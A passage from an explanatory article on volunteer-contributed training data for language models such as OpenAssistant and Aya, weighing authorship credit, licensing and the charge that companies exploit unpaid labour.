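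*Apertus* used volunteers on an even smaller scale. Its developers had a language model sort prompts into controversial and uncontroversial ones, then checked its answers against 800 labels from volunteers at their own universities. The model matched the volunteers 73% of the time. Any two volunteers agreed with each other only 66% of the time, so the model probably did about as well as these labels could measure.

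### The dispute over unpaid work

Supporters of volunteer data point out that it belongs to everyone. OpenAssistant and Aya both released their data under a licence that lets anyone use it, including the volunteers and people building products for their own communities. Sara Hooker, who led Cohere For AI, told Axios that the biggest goal was for Aya's networks to "spur bottom up collaborations". The exam benchmarks are decent evidence that such collaborations followed. Hooker called the model itself in some ways a "bandaid" for wider problems with multilingual AI.

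Some volunteers also got authorship credit, which helps in a research career. The Aya dataset paper by Singh and colleagues lists its first three authors as members of the Cohere For AI Community, the lab's open network, not as employees. OpenAssistant's paper has 18 authors. Contractors who label data for companies almost never get authorship. But most of the volunteers aren't authors either, and helping to run the project counted more toward authorship than writing good pairs.

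Criticism of companies' reliance on volunteer work predates language models. In the essay "Free Labor" (2000), the media theorist Tiziana Terranova argued that internet companies depended on and exploited work that people gave willingly. One of her examples was AOL, an internet provider whose volunteers hosted its chat rooms. Some of them sued for wages, and AOL eventually paid $15 million to settle. In 2023, David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker made a related argument about AI. They wrote that companies that release open software get improvements from outsiders without paying for them, and that openness does little to weaken the largest firms because they still control the computing power.

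This criticism applies less to OpenAssistant, since LAION is a non-profit and the organisers were mostly unpaid too. Aya is a harder case because Cohere For AI belongs to a company that sells multilingual models to businesses, although Axios described the lab as a non-profit. Cohere got publicity, contacts in 119 countries and data in languages for which it would have struggled to hire anyone. Ambassadors set weekly targets, which makes the work look a little more like a job.

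AOL's volunteers, however, improved a service that only AOL could sell, while Cohere's competitors could download the Aya Dataset the day Cohere published it. This difference considerably weakens the charge of exploitation but doesn't eliminate it, because free data is most useful to those who can afford to train on it. A commenter in OpenAssistant's GitHub thread made the same point about finished models. The commenter's graphics card had 11 gigabytes of memory, more than most people's, but still couldn't run the assistant, so a promise to make it available to everyone seemed empty once the public site was gone.

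Licences can also become stricter for later models. Cohere released Aya-101 under the same permissive licence as the data, but Cohere Labs released the much newer Tiny Aya under one that forbids commercial use. An Aya volunteer could therefore build a paid tutoring app with Aya-101 but would need Cohere's permission to use Tiny Aya. The data's licence allows anyone to train a model on the volunteers' work and restrict the result.

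Organisers could avoid some of these disputes by telling volunteers before they start how long the site will run, who may profit from the data and what licence any resulting model will have. Aya's volunteers, especially those who wrote in Malagasy, would also have wanted to know which languages the next model would support.
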